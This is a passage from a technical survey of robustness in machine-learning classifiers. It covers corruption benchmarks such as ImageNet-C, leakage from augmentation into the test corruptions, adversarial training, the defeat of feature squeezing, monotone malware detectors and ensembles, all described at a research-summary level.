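*From Snow to Rain* (2026) tests a combination of augmentation and adversarial search on traffic signs, using learned models of snow and rain. Searching for the most damaging weather gave the best results overall. Drawing the weather at random took far less computation and was not significantly worse at the highest severity. Training on mild weather helped more with mild corruptions, and severe weather with extreme ones.

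### The ImageNet-C test

The standard test of corruption robustness comes from Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. ImageNet-C applies 15 corruptions to ImageNet's validation photographs:

- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression

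Each has five severities, which makes 75 altered versions of every photograph. Some corruptions are harder than others, so the score compares a model's errors with those of AlexNet, a network from 2012:

corruption error = (sum of the model's five error rates) / (sum of AlexNet's five error rates)

The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of the 15 results, written as a percentage. Suppose a model's error rates in fog are 30%, 35%, 45%, 55% and 70%, and AlexNet's are 55%, 65%, 75%, 85% and 90%. The sums are 235 and 370, so the model's corruption error for fog is 64%. A second score, the relative corruption error, first subtracts each model's clean error from its error rates. If the clean errors are 24% for the model and 44% for AlexNet, the sums fall to 115 and 150, and the result is 77%. Most of the model's advantage over AlexNet in fog was therefore already present on clean images.

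Hendrycks and Dietterich found that pattern in real networks. ResNet-50 had a clean error of 23.9%, compared with AlexNet's 43.5%, and an mCE of 76.7. On the relative score, however, the networks had hardly improved since AlexNet.

Later augmentation methods brought large gains. In 2021, a ResNet-50 trained with AugMix and DeepAugment, which distorts images inside an image-processing network, had an average error of 41.0% on ImageNet-C, compared with 58.1% with ordinary training. Progress since then is harder to interpret because many recent models were trained on billions of web images that already include blur, noise and JPEG damage.

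Hendrycks and Dietterich asked researchers not to train on the 15 test corruptions but allowed other distortions, such as uniform noise. This leaves a large loophole, because some of the allowed distortions closely resemble the test corruptions. Speckle noise, for example, is very similar to Gaussian noise. When Laugros and colleagues trained a network on speckle noise but not Gaussian noise, it kept 97% of its clean accuracy under Gaussian noise, compared with 81% for an ordinary network.

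### General robustness or likeness?

A low loss on ImageNet-C after augmentation could therefore mean that the model is robust to corruptions in general, or that its training images happened to resemble the test images. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) tried to distinguish between these explanations in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*.

The first corruption tested was motion blur, on CIFAR-10. Networks trained on geometric transforms did much better on it than an ordinary network, although none had been trained on motion blur. Colour transforms gave no benefit. The training method overlaid several altered copies of each photograph, and overlaying a few shifted copies produces something that looks like motion blur.

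To measure such likeness, Mintun and colleagues took a network trained with standard augmentation and recorded the values in its last hidden layer. They described each transform t by how much it changes these values on average:

f(t) = average over photographs of ( features of altered photograph − features of original )

The minimal sample distance between an augmentation scheme and a corruption is then

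distance = smallest ‖ f(a) − average f(c) ‖ over all sampled augmentations a

where c runs over random versions of the corruption. They used the closest sample because a few similar training images are enough. In one experiment, they trained networks on mixtures of impulse noise and motion blur. The error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the training images contained it.

In the main experiment, they trained one network with each possible subset of nine simple transforms, five geometric and four of colour, which gives 2⁹ = 512 schemes. For each of the 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, the small-image version of the test, they ranked the schemes by distance and by error, then compared the two rankings. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely, was above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions. Brightness was an exception, perhaps because the network's features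 represent it poorly.

Part of this correlation may come from variety. A scheme with more transforms produces more varied images, which tends to reduce its distance to any corruption, and variety might help for other reasons as well. But individual transforms also had specific effects. Solarizing, which creates bright pixels, brought a scheme closer to impulse noise, and sideways shifts brought it closer to motion blur, but neither brought it much closer to the other corruption.

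Mintun and colleagues then designed 30 new corruptions and kept the ten least like those in ImageNet-C. They set the severities so that a network with standard training had about the same error rate on the new set as on ImageNet-C, and they finalized the new set before looking at the results of any special augmentation. The table gives average error rates for ResNet-50 on the two sets. The last column is the reduction in error on the new set divided by the reduction on ImageNet-C.

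| Training | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on dissimilar set | Share of the gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 58.1% | 57.7% | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% | 65% |
| Style transfer | 52.4% | 55.8% | 33% |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | 60% |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% | 13% |
| ANT (learned noise) | 48.8% | 53.9% | 41% |
| DeepAugment | 46.6% | 51.0% | 58% |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% | 55% |

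AugMix and Patch Gaussian performed equally well on ImageNet-C, but Patch Gaussian lost almost all its benefit on the new set of corruptions. Five other robust models that did not rely mainly on augmentation had no consistent drop, so the new set is not simply harder. Low loss on ImageNet-C after training with augmentation therefore reflects both general robustness and similarity between the augmentations and the test corruptions. The proportions vary greatly between methods and can't be determined from ImageNet-C alone.

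Even the results in the last column depend on a few corruptions. Without two of the ten (a noise pattern and a checkerboard), AutoAugment's error is 57.3% and Patch Gaussian's is 57.2%, practically the same as the 57.4% of standard training. AugMix still has a modest advantage, at 54.3%.

### 93.54% on CIFAR-10-C

Siedel, Regmi and colleagues (2025) report results on both the old and the dissimilar sets in *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness*. They combined a million generated images with TrivialAugment and style transfer from 1,000 paintings. About half the images in each pass through the training data were generated. These are some of their accuracies on CIFAR-10.

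| Training images | Clean | CIFAR-10-C | Dissimilar set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crops and flips only | 94.6% | 71.6% | 70.5% |
| + generated images | 95.8% | 72.8% | 74.8% |
| + Random Erasing | 95.9% | 72.9% | 78.4% |
| + Mixup and CutMix | 96.6% | 74.6% | 80.3% |
| + AugMix | 95.8% | 86.6% | 82.5% |
| + TrivialAugment, erasing and noise | 96.8% | 91.7% | 86.1% |
| + full combination, erasing and noise | 96.5% | 92.4% | 86.5% |
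| The same, trained for 600 passes | 97.0% | 93.5% | 88.4% |

The last row shows the record accuracy of 93.54% on CIFAR-10-C. NoisyMix, the previous best method, reached 92.8% with equally long training. The record network fails on 6.5% of CIFAR-10-C and 11.6% of the dissimilar set. Most of the improvement carried over to the dissimilar set, so the augmentations' similarity to CIFAR-10-C can't explain all of it. But the gap between the two sets is about five points, compared with about one for the network trained only on crops and flips.

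On CIFAR-10, the elaborate parts of the method add little. Simple transforms, erasing and noise come within a percentage point of the full combination at the same training length. The difference is much larger on TinyImageNet, a harder dataset with fewer images per class, where generated images, style transfer and TrivialAugment together reach 49.3% on the old corruptions, against 40.3% for the simple mixture. Siedel and colleagues report the best of three runs, which makes small differences look more meaningful than they are.

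Mintun and colleagues chose a new set of corruptions to be unlike those in ImageNet-C. Random Erasing gained one point on the old set and eight on the new one, which includes checkerboards and lines that hide parts of the image, as erasing does. Corruptions chosen to differ from ImageNet-C can still closely resemble a model's training images.

### Models trained on the web

The same problem affects large models. *Distilling Vision Transformers for Distortion-Robust Representation Learning* (2026) credits pretraining on large datasets with substantial gains in robustness. But in *LAION-C* (2025), Li, Klein and colleagues easily found images resembling ImageNet-C's noise, blur, weather and digital damage in LAION, a huge collection of web images used for training. A good score on ImageNet-C may only mean that the model was trained on similar damage.

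Li and colleagues created six distortions that hardly ever occur online. One rebuilds a photograph as a mosaic of other pictures, and another covers it with stickers. A large vision transformer pretrained on LAION classified 99.8% of undistorted photographs correctly in a simplified 16-class task, but averaged only 57% on the six distortions. After they trained it on the distortions, it averaged 88%. The rise shows that the distorted images still contained enough information to classify most of them, and that a score can improve substantially when a model has trained on the distortions used to test it.

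Li and colleagues also tested 19 people in a laboratory. The best models matched or beat the best person on most distortions, which is good evidence that some large models cope with unfamiliar distortions. But the models made different mistakes from people and may have used cues such as the background.

Scale alone improves robustness fairly slowly. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 models on ImageNet-C and five other kinds of disturbance. Models trained on ten times as much data misclassified about 3 percentage points fewer of the images they had classified correctly before the disturbance. Models trained on larger datasets also tended to be larger, so this small gain may not be due to the data alone.

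*Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested six large models from companies including OpenAI and Meta on nine kinds of ordinary photo edit, such as JPEG compression and brightness changes. It found that the models were generally not robust. The edits changed the lists of numbers that the models produce to describe an image, and classifiers that used these numbers became less accurate.

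### Corruptions and attacks

Laugros and colleagues concluded that robustness to corruptions is independent of robustness to adversarial attacks. Training on ten common corruptions barely helped against attacks. A network trained on PGD attacks kept an average of 85% of its clean accuracy under the ten corruptions, the same as an ordinary network.

But that average combines large gains and losses that cancel out. PGD training raised the share of accuracy kept under Gaussian noise from 81% to 95%, and under blur from 78% to 94%. It lowered the share from 87% to 75% when contrast was reduced, and from 89% to 81% when the image was shifted. "Independent" is a poor description because adversarial training makes models more robust to some corruptions and less robust to others.

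Nicolas Ford, Justin Gilmer and colleagues argued in 2019 that errors in noise and adversarial examples have the same underlying cause. Their argument uses a theorem about Gaussian noise. If a model misclassifies a share μ of the noisy copies of an image, and μ is below one half, then at least half the copies lie within an L2 distance of

d = −σ × Φ⁻¹(μ)

from some image that the model gets wrong, where Φ⁻¹ is the same function as in randomized smoothing. With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, d is 0.23. The noise itself typically moves a CIFAR-10 image by 5.5, about 24 times as far. A model that makes even rare errors in noise must therefore have adversarial examples close by.

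The formula also explains why training on noise protects so little against attacks. Cutting the error rate in noise from 10% to 0.1% raises d only from 0.13 to 0.31. The usual L2 limit for attacks on CIFAR-10 is 0.5. For most noisy copies to be farther than that from an error, the error rate would have to fall below about 3 in 10 million, which is too low to measure with an ordinary test set.

Yoo and Yoon (2025) tested five augmentation methods in *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness*. PixMix, which mixes photographs with patterns such as fractals, performed best on CIFAR-10. It reduced the error on corrupted images from 30.5% to 10.6% and the error under an L2 attack from 77.7% to 65.2%, but increased the error under an L-infinity attack from 98.5% to 99.5%.

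Yoo and Yoon argue that an augmentation helps more reliably if some altered copies stay close to the original. Their style transfer method produced no such copies and increased errors on corrupted CIFAR-100 images. Siedel and colleagues found the opposite effect on CIFAR-100, where style transfer alone raised accuracy from 49% to 62%. They left some photographs unstyled and varied the strength of the style on generated images, which may explain the difference.

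*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) describes an experiment that narrows an internal layer of a vision transformer. As the layer shrank, accuracy fell on clean images as well as on corrupted ones, where it dropped from 77.2% to 50.2%. Robustness to attacks was poor at every width. A model can therefore handle corruptions better because it has become a better classifier, without becoming harder to attack.

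Adversarial training protects a model against attacks, but it can make the model less robust to distribution shift. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) supports an earlier finding that this can happen when a misleading correlation in the data changes, such as one between a class and its usual background. It also identifies exceptions when the attacks used in training are weak.

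### Augmentation inside adversarial training

Since adversarially trained networks overfit badly, augmentation ought to help them. Rice and colleagues and two other teams tried it and found no benefit beyond early stopping. Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness*, discovered that it needed to be combined with weight averaging. After each training step, the developer updates a second set of weights:

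average weights = 0.999 × old average + 0.001 × current weights

The second set of weights is roughly an average over the last thousand steps, and the developer uses it as the final model. Averaging works best when the recent networks are all good but make different mistakes. With ordinary crops, robust overfitting makes the later networks worse, and the average declines with them. CutMix prevents this decline. Without averaging, CutMix only matched the best robust accuracy that ordinary crops reached before overfitting, but with averaging it beat crops with averaging by 3.06 points.

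Their best CIFAR-10 model reached 60.07% robust accuracy at 8/255 without extra data, 2.9 percentage points above the previous best. Mixup gained only 0.9 points. A developer who had tested CutMix without averaging would have dismissed it, so a technique that fails when tested alone may still help in combination with others.

### From artificial to real shifts

Artificial corruptions are useful if they predict failures on real photographs. Rohan Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models in 2020 and found that robustness to artificial changes often did not carry over to natural ones, such as newly collected photographs or video frames. They compared each model's accuracy on the shifted data with what its clean accuracy would predict, so that higher overall accuracy alone did not count as robustness. Training on larger and more varied datasets helped most, but only in some cases.

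Hendrycks and other colleagues soon reported that augmentation did improve performance on some real shifts. Mintun and colleagues suggest that both findings may be right, because the two teams used different images and augmentation would help when the real images resemble the altered training images.

A newer study supports this explanation. In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) tested models that label every pixel of a street scene. They compared the models' scores on artificially corrupted scenes with those on real scenes in fog, rain and snow and at night.

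| Artificial corruption | Real condition | Correlation between scores |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All conditions | 0.76 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.27 |

The evidence is too weak to support Agnihotri and colleagues' conclusion that researchers don't need to collect real images in bad conditions. Performance in artificial fog accounts for only about 12% of the variation between models in real fog (0.35²), and performance in artificial frost predicts it better. The high overall correlation may also arise partly because better models score higher on everything, which is why Taori and colleagues adjusted for clean accuracy. Even a perfect correlation would only put the models in the right order, and a car manufacturer couldn't use it to work out how many pedestrians a model misses in fog.

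### Which disturbances to hold out

Mintun and colleagues propose dividing disturbances as developers already divide photographs, with separate sets for training, for choosing settings and for the final test. The experiments above suggest a rule for dividing them:

1. Divide the disturbances before training, and put similar ones in the same group.
2. Judge similarity by measurement, for example with the minimal sample distance or by training on one disturbance and testing on the other.
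3. Keep whole groups out of both training and the choice of settings, and check whether the pretraining data already contained them.
4. Report the error on familiar and held-out disturbances, with the errors of an untreated model beside them.
5. Include real photographs from the conditions in which people will use the model.

A corruption's name is a poor guide to which other corruptions it resembles. In experiments by Mintun and colleagues, frosted-glass blur behaved more like noise than like blur. Zimmerli and colleagues trained networks on photographs covered with coloured geometric masks. The resulting robustness extended to masks with new structures but not to masks in new colours, so testing only new structures would have overstated the networks' robustness.

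Training on one corruption does not always help with others. *AR2* (2025) describes a method that repairs a network for one ImageNet-C corruption at a time. The repair maintained or improved robustness in 138 of 210 cases and reduced it in the other 72.

A developer who expects fog will still want to train on fog. To estimate robustness to unseen corruptions as well, they can train several trial models, each with one group of corruptions left out for testing, and then train the final model on everything. Laugros and colleagues used the trial-model step, leaving out one of their ten disturbances at a time. Each network was slightly more robust to the missing disturbance than an ordinary network. Under Gaussian noise, for example, the network trained without it kept 83% of its clean accuracy, compared with 81% for an ordinary network and 96% for one trained on all ten disturbances. The 83%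 is a better guide than the 96% to performance under a disturbance that nobody anticipated.

A test set covers only a small sample of disturbance types, however many photographs it contains. Suppose a model passes on all ten held-out types, and these are a random sample of the types it will meet. At 95% confidence, it could still fail on up to 26% of the types it will meet (1 − 0.05^(1/10)). Real test sets are not random samples, because researchers choose disturbances they can think of and program.

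## Feature engineering and inputs that are hard to disturb

Adversarial training and data augmentation help a model handle disturbances. A developer can also change what the model receives, so that some disturbances never reach it. A model's features are the quantities it uses to compute its answer. They may be raw pixel values or something computed from the input, such as the main colour of a road sign or the number of functions a program imports.

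### Removing, coarsening, adding and restricting

| Operation | Example | What no longer helps an attacker or harms by accident | What still does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing features | A sign classifier reads only greyscale photographs | Coloured light that leaves the brightness unchanged | Any change in brightness |
| Coarsening features | Software rounds every pixel to black or white | Changes that don't cross the rounding threshold | Small changes to pixels near the threshold |
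| Adding robust features | A separate check finds the sign's main colour | Changes that make a stop sign look like a blue sign to the classifier but leave it red | Confusion between two red signs, or a change that fools the colour check |
| Restricting their use | A malware score may rise but never fall as a program grows | Harmless content added to a harmful program | Removing or disguising the harmful content |

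Removing a feature protects completely against changes to it, but the model then depends more on the others. Each of the linear classifier's 100 features has a weight of 0.1. If a developer removes 50 equally informative features and doubles the remaining weights to restore the margin, an attacker who can change every remaining feature by 0.1 can still lower the margin by 1.0, and one broken sensor can lower it by twice as much as before. Removal is worthwhile mainly when the discarded features are easier to disturb than the remaining ones.

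### When rounding helps

Suppose a classifier rounds a feature to the nearest multiple of 0.4. If the feature's values are evenly spread, a rise of 0.1 leaves the rounded value unchanged three times out of four. The rest of the time, rounding makes the change four times as large. For example, a rise from 0.19 to 0.29 moves the rounded value from 0 to 0.4.

This can lower the average loss and raise the worst-case loss at the same time. Say the right answer is "no", and the classifier gives it whenever the feature is below 0.3, with a margin of 10 × (0.3 − value). The true value is 0.19. Noise raises it by 0.1 in 5% of readings, lowers it by 0.1 in another 5% and leaves the rest alone. These are the logistic losses:

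| Reading | Share of readings | Loss without rounding | Loss with rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.19 | 90% | 0.29 | 0.05 |
| 0.09 | 5% | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| 0.29 | 5% | 0.64 | 1.31 |
| Average | | 0.30 | 0.11 |

The average loss falls by almost two-thirds because rounding usually lowers the value to 0, far from the decision threshold. But the highest loss doubles, and the answer at 0.29 changes from right to wrong. A tester who averages over the noise would see an improvement, even though an attacker who can raise the value by 0.1 can now cause an error that wasn't possible before rounding.

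When there are many features, the benefit of rounding depends on where their values lie relative to the rounding thresholds. If the 100 features of the linear classifier are evenly spread, an attacker who lowers them all by 0.1 pushes about 25 across a threshold. Each of those falls by 0.4 and has a weight of 0.1, so the margin drops by 25 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 1.0, the same as without rounding.

Rounding pixel values resists attack much better on handwritten digits than on colour photographs. *Robust Classification using Robust Feature Augmentation* (Eykholt, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) reports that about 82% of MNIST pixel values are close to 0 and 8% are close to 1, with the rest fairly evenly spread in between. If software rounds at 0.5 and an attacker can change each pixel by up to 0.3, only about 60 of the 784 pixels in a typical digit can cross the threshold. Pixel values in colour photographs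 are not clustered at the extremes in this way. If they are rounded to 16 levels per colour, an attacker with the usual CIFAR-10 limit of 8/255 can push over 90% of evenly spread values to a neighbouring level.

### Feature squeezing and its defeat

Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, tested coarsening on three image collections. They rounded colours to fewer levels, or smoothed the image by replacing each pixel with the median of its neighbours. The attackers in their main tests didn't know about the defence. On MNIST, rounding to black and white raised average accuracy under attack from 13.0% to 62.7%. On CIFAR-10, smoothing raised it from 2.3% to 77.3% but lowered accuracy on unattacked images from 94.8% to 89.3%.

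The detector that Xu and colleagues proposed runs the classifier on the original image and on several squeezed versions. For each squeezed version, it adds up how much each class's probability differs from the original's. The largest sum is the image's score. If the classifier gives "3" and "8" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 on the original but 0.2 and 0.8 on one squeezed version, the sum for that version is 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4. The detector rejects images whose score exceeds a threshold. It caught 98.2% of successful attacks on MNIST, 84.5% on CIFAR-10 and 85.9% on ImageNet, and wrongly rejected between 4% and 8% of ordinary images.

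Within months, *Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) described adaptive attacks that searched for images the model would misclassify both before and after squeezing. The attacks succeeded on every image tested. The table gives the average L2 size of the changes they required.

| Collection | No defence | Colour rounding | Smoothing | Combined detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
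| MNIST | 1.38 | 3.86 | 1.29 | 4.76 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.21 | 0.95 | 0.21 | 0.60 |

Smoothing gave no protection. On CIFAR-10, the detector even rated the attacked images as less suspicious than the originals, with an average score of 0.168 against 0.225.

The detector did force attackers to make larger changes, and Xu and colleagues objected that anyone can fool a classifier with unlimited changes. They ran the adaptive attack on their own MNIST model with a much stricter threshold. It succeeded on 68% of images without a limit and on 1% when no pixel could change by more than 0.3. The 1% probably understates the attack's success, because they let it search without a limit and then reduced its changes to fit. An attack that respects the limit from the start can look for changes that work within it. Choosing the rounding threshold at random reduced the unlimited attack's success from 68% to 17%,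 but an attacker who prepared for three thresholds at once raised it to 46.5%.

*Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength* (2018) then showed that stronger settings of standard attacks could also get past the detector with little visible distortion. Squeezing is now mainly of historical interest as a defence for photographs. Its original detection rates measured how well it worked against attackers who did not know about it.

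### Adding features that should stay the same

Rounding has withstood attacks better on MNIST, where the data suit it. Eykholt and colleagues put a rounding step in front of two networks, one ordinary and one adversarially trained, and attacked both with PGD, using 20 random starts per image.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, limit 0.3 | Robust accuracy, limit 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|
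| Ordinary | 99.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Ordinary with rounding | 98.9% | 74.6% | 64.1% |
| Adversarially trained | 98.0% | 89.7% | 34.9% |
| Adversarially trained with rounding | 99.3% | 91% | 87.1% |

At the perturbation limit used in training, rounding added little to adversarial training. Slightly beyond that limit, accuracy collapsed without rounding but barely changed with it, since a black pixel raised by 0.35 still rounds to black. This protection ends at 0.5, where an attacker can make any pixel round to black or white. Adding rounding also cut the time adversarial training took to reach 90% robust accuracy from 273 minutes to 19. Rounding hides the gradient that PGD follows, so a gradient-free search would be a useful check.

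For traffic signs, Eykholt and colleagues added colour, a feature that people already rely on. An extractor labels the sign as mainly red, blue or yellow, and the system accepts the classifier's answer only if the predicted type of sign has that colour. When attacks made the classifier mistake a stop sign for a blue or yellow sign, the extractor still labelled it red over 93% of the time.

Those attacks targeted the classifier and ignored the extractor. When Eykholt and colleagues searched for changes of the same size that would alter the extracted colour, they found none for about 75% of the stop signs. The failures were mostly poor photographs, including very dark ones, so the check is least reliable in bad light, which also makes signs harder to classify. The check also can't help when an attack turns "stop" into "do not enter", because both signs are red.

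### Malware, spam and attacks that add

In spam and malware detection, experts design many of the features by hand, and attackers have unusual freedom. A program's bytes, unlike an altered photograph, don't have to look right to a person. As Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025) point out in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, the attacker only has to keep the program working, so limiting the size of the change makes little sense. Adding useless content is easy to automate, but removing a function the program imports requires its source code.

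Spammers could evade word-based filters this way more than twenty years ago, by padding their messages with "good words" from legitimate email. *More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) recounts this history and describes an attack on PDFrate, a detector of malicious PDF files. Šrndić and Laskov inserted content into malicious files and lowered PDFrate's scores for them from nearly 100% to a median of about 33%.

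One response is to use conserved features, which an attacker can't change without breaking the program's harmful function. *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* (2017) found that including them significantly improved the defence of PDF detectors. Gimenez and colleagues doubt that a detector can rely on unchangeable features alone, because an attacker can alter almost any feature at least partly by bloating the program. They recommend features that an attacker can only increase, together with a monotone classifier, whose score never falls when a feature rises. If an attacker turns program P into P′, then

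features(P) ≤ features(P′), and therefore score(P) ≤ score(P′)

A program that the detector has caught stays caught, however much the attacker adds. This is a certificate without a distance limit.

Robustness depends on choosing the right features. If 10 of a file's 100 characters are the letter x, adding 100 other characters leaves the count of x at 10 but halves its share to 5%. Additions can lower a proportion but not a count, yet a standard set of malware features includes proportions. An attacker can still lower a count by replacing one function call, CreateFile, with the equivalent CreateFileEx, but this does not change the combined count of both calls. Gimenez and colleagues prove that any detector that resists a given set of transformations can be rewritten as a monotone classifier on suitable features, so the difficulty lies in finding those features. Their ERDALT system learns them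 from examples of attacks, so its robustness is limited by the quality of those examples.

Neural networks can be made monotone by keeping their weights non-negative. According to *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018), an attacker can then fool the model only by removing features. Kouzemtchenko (2018), in *Defending Malware Classification Networks Against Adversarial Perturbations with Non-Negative Weight Restrictions*, tried softer limits on the weights to recover the accuracy lost under strict ones. *Mal2GCN* (2021) reports that other researchers still evaded a non-negative version of MalConv by appending content, an attack its designers had expected it to resist. The guarantee holds only if every step from the file to the score is monotone, including feature extraction.

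Monotone detectors have usually caught less malware, because evidence that a program is harmless can't lower its score. Herzog and colleagues cite an earlier one whose detection rate was about 13% lower as a result. They designed MalSets, their detector for Android apps, to avoid this loss. It converts the text of each feature into a list of numbers, takes the maximum at each position across all the lists, and feeds these maxima to a monotone classifier. Added features can raise the maxima but never lower them. Many other detectors effectively add up the evidence. If one suspicious feature counts +3 and one harmless feature −1, the sum is 2, and five more harmless features lower it to −3, while the maximum stays at 3.

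Because MalSets works from the text of a feature, it can also use features that didn't exist during training. This matters because 85% of the distinct features in the test period never occurred in the training year. Over 30 months of test data from Google Play, none of five families of attack evaded it, including attacks that used full knowledge of the model. It also had the highest F1 score under attack. F1 combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that are correct. Herzog and colleagues left out attacks that remove or obfuscate content, although they acknowledge that such attacks are feasible.

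### Features that people can't see

Experts know roughly what a malicious program needs in order to work. It is much less clear which features an image classifier uses, or which of them it could do without. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that adversarial examples exist because classifiers use real but fragile patterns in the data. With labels y of +1 or −1, they define

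usefulness of feature f = E[ y × f(x) ]

robust usefulness = E[ min y × f(x + δ) ], where the minimum runs over every allowed change δ

A non-robust feature is useful for predicting the label, but an attacker can remove or reverse that link. In the artificial data Tsipras and colleagues used to illustrate their argument, the attack lowers the usefulness of each weak feature from 0.3 to −0.3 and that of the strong feature from 0.9 to 0.3.

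To find out whether photographs contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks mislabelled:

1. Take a training photograph, say of a dog, and pick another class at random, say "cat".
2. Alter the photograph slightly until an ordinary network classifies it as a cat.
3. Label it "cat", although people still see a dog.
4. Train a new network on these pictures alone and test it on ordinary photographs.

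On CIFAR-10, the new network classified 63.3% of ordinary test photographs correctly, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing. It had learned to recognise real cats from pictures in which only the invisible changes indicated a cat. A stricter version of the experiment gave every class a fixed replacement label, so that all dogs were labelled "cat". A network that relied on visible shapes would then get nearly every ordinary photograph wrong, but the network trained this way got 43.7% right.

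Ilyas and colleagues also tried to remove the non-robust features. They adjusted the pixels of a random photograph until an adversarially trained network's internal values matched those for a chosen training image, then gave the new picture that image's label. A network trained on these pictures without adversarial training was fairly accurate and fairly robust. Eykholt and colleagues put the gain in robust accuracy at about 45% and the loss in clean accuracy at 10%, and note that adversarial training on the original photographs still gave a more robust network. When Ilyas and colleagues used an ordinary network to make the pictures, the network trained on them had close to zero robustness.

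The experiments show convincingly that some adversarial changes carry information about the label, but not that all of them do. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples from which a new network learns nothing useful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs", weaknesses in one set of weights, and removing features from the data wouldn't necessarily fix them. Gabriel Goh found that a small part of the 63.3% accuracy could come from robust features that leaked into the altered pictures. That objection doesn't apply to the stricter version of the experiment, because its robust features point to the wrong class.

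Other replies concern what the fragile features are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many are small parts of things people recognise, such as a cat's whiskers. If so, a developer can't remove them without damaging the robust features that contain them. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether fragile features are useful in general, since a network should be able to learn good representations from useful features alone.

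### Learned features in 2026

In *Suppress and Diversify*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) looked for features inside networks that are robust to corruptions such as noise and fog. They counted a feature as robust if it changed little relative to the change in the image. Such features were rarer in deeper layers. When they kept only the more robust half of the features in a network's first stage, accuracy fell less under corruption than when they kept the other half.

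One training method favours robust features and adds varied copies of them. For ResNet-50, it modestly lowered the average corruption error over four test sets, from 78.1 to 75.3, but also lowered clean accuracy from 75.7% to 74.5%. A feature that never changes meets the definition of perfectly robust but gives the network no information, so the method also has to reward features that distinguish between classes.

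Robust features may also be worse for privacy. In a model inversion attack, someone with access to a face classifier tries to reconstruct the faces in its training photographs. Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026), in *Reducing Information Dependency Does Not Cause Training Data Privacy*, reversed adversarial training to make classifiers rely more on non-robust features. They altered a photograph of one person until the classifier gave another person's name, then trained it to give that second name. A separate network identified the person in 84% of reconstructions from normally trained classifiers and in 6.5% of those from classifiers trained with the reversed method.

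The reversed classifiers were easier to fool with adversarial examples. Torp and colleagues found a similar trade-off in earlier privacy defences, where each percentage-point drop in leakage was associated with a drop of about 0.31 points in robust accuracy at a perturbation limit of 0.0025, less than a tenth of 8/255. A developer who removes non-robust features to resist attacks may therefore make the faces in the training set easier to recover.

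### New features, new attacks

Adding content to a file can't lower the maliciousness score that a monotone malware detector gives it. If attackers can only add content, the detector's robust loss on malware therefore equals its clean loss, and a tester can measure it on an ordinary test set without running any attacks. The same is true of any model if the attacker can change only features that the developer has removed. In both cases, the low loss depends on a proof and an assumption about the attacker, and the test can't check that assumption. For example, a spammer who misspells a suspicious word removes one feature and adds another, which a guarantee about additions doesn't cover.

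Losses for two sets of features are comparable only if the tester disturbs the same real inputs in the same way. Changing the features directly may produce combinations that no working program could have, which makes the detector look weaker than it is. This method can also miss attacks that real programs allow. The 2017 study of conserved features found that training against these simplified, feature-level attacks worked for PDF detectors based on a file's content but had limited effect for those based on its structure.

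Testing with the old attacks isn't enough either, because engineered features can create weaknesses that the original model didn't have. For example, coloured light on a stop sign may matter more once a colour check can override the classifier. Xu and colleagues describe an image whose pixels are all 0.49 or 0.51. It looks plain grey to a person, but rounding each pixel to 0 or 1 can turn it into any digit the attacker chooses.

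## Ensembles of models

Engineers have long protected machines against faults by installing redundant parts. If an aircraft has three flight computers and one breaks, the other two can outvote it. *Inspect, Understand, Overcome* (Houben, Abrecht and colleagues, 2021) lists redundancy among the ways to make neural networks safer. An ensemble applies this idea to models, for example by having several classifiers label the same photograph.

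In majority voting, each member names one label and the label with the most votes wins. In averaging, the system takes the mean of the probabilities that the members give to each label and picks the label with the highest mean. The two methods can produce different answers. Suppose three members must choose between "stop", which is correct, and "yield", and they give "stop" probabilities of 0.55, 0.55 and 0.05. "Stop" wins the vote, but its average probability is only 0.38, so averaging picks "yield". If the probabilities are instead 0.45, 0.45 and 0.95, averaging correctly picks "stop", even though two of the three members vote for "yield". Averaging gives confident members more influence, which is dangerous if an attacker can make one of them confidently wrong.

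### What a vote gains

Three sign classifiers each misread 10% of signs. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least two are wrong is

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

so voting cuts the error rate from 10% to 2.8%. If all three misread the same signs, the rate stays at 10%. The last column of the table assumes an attack that fools each member on 40% of inputs.

| How the failures fall | Vote fails if each member fails on 10% | Vote fails if each member fails on 40% |
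|---|---|---|
| Overlapping as little as possible | 0% | 10% |
| Independently | 2.8% | 35.2% |
| All on the same inputs | 10% | 40% |
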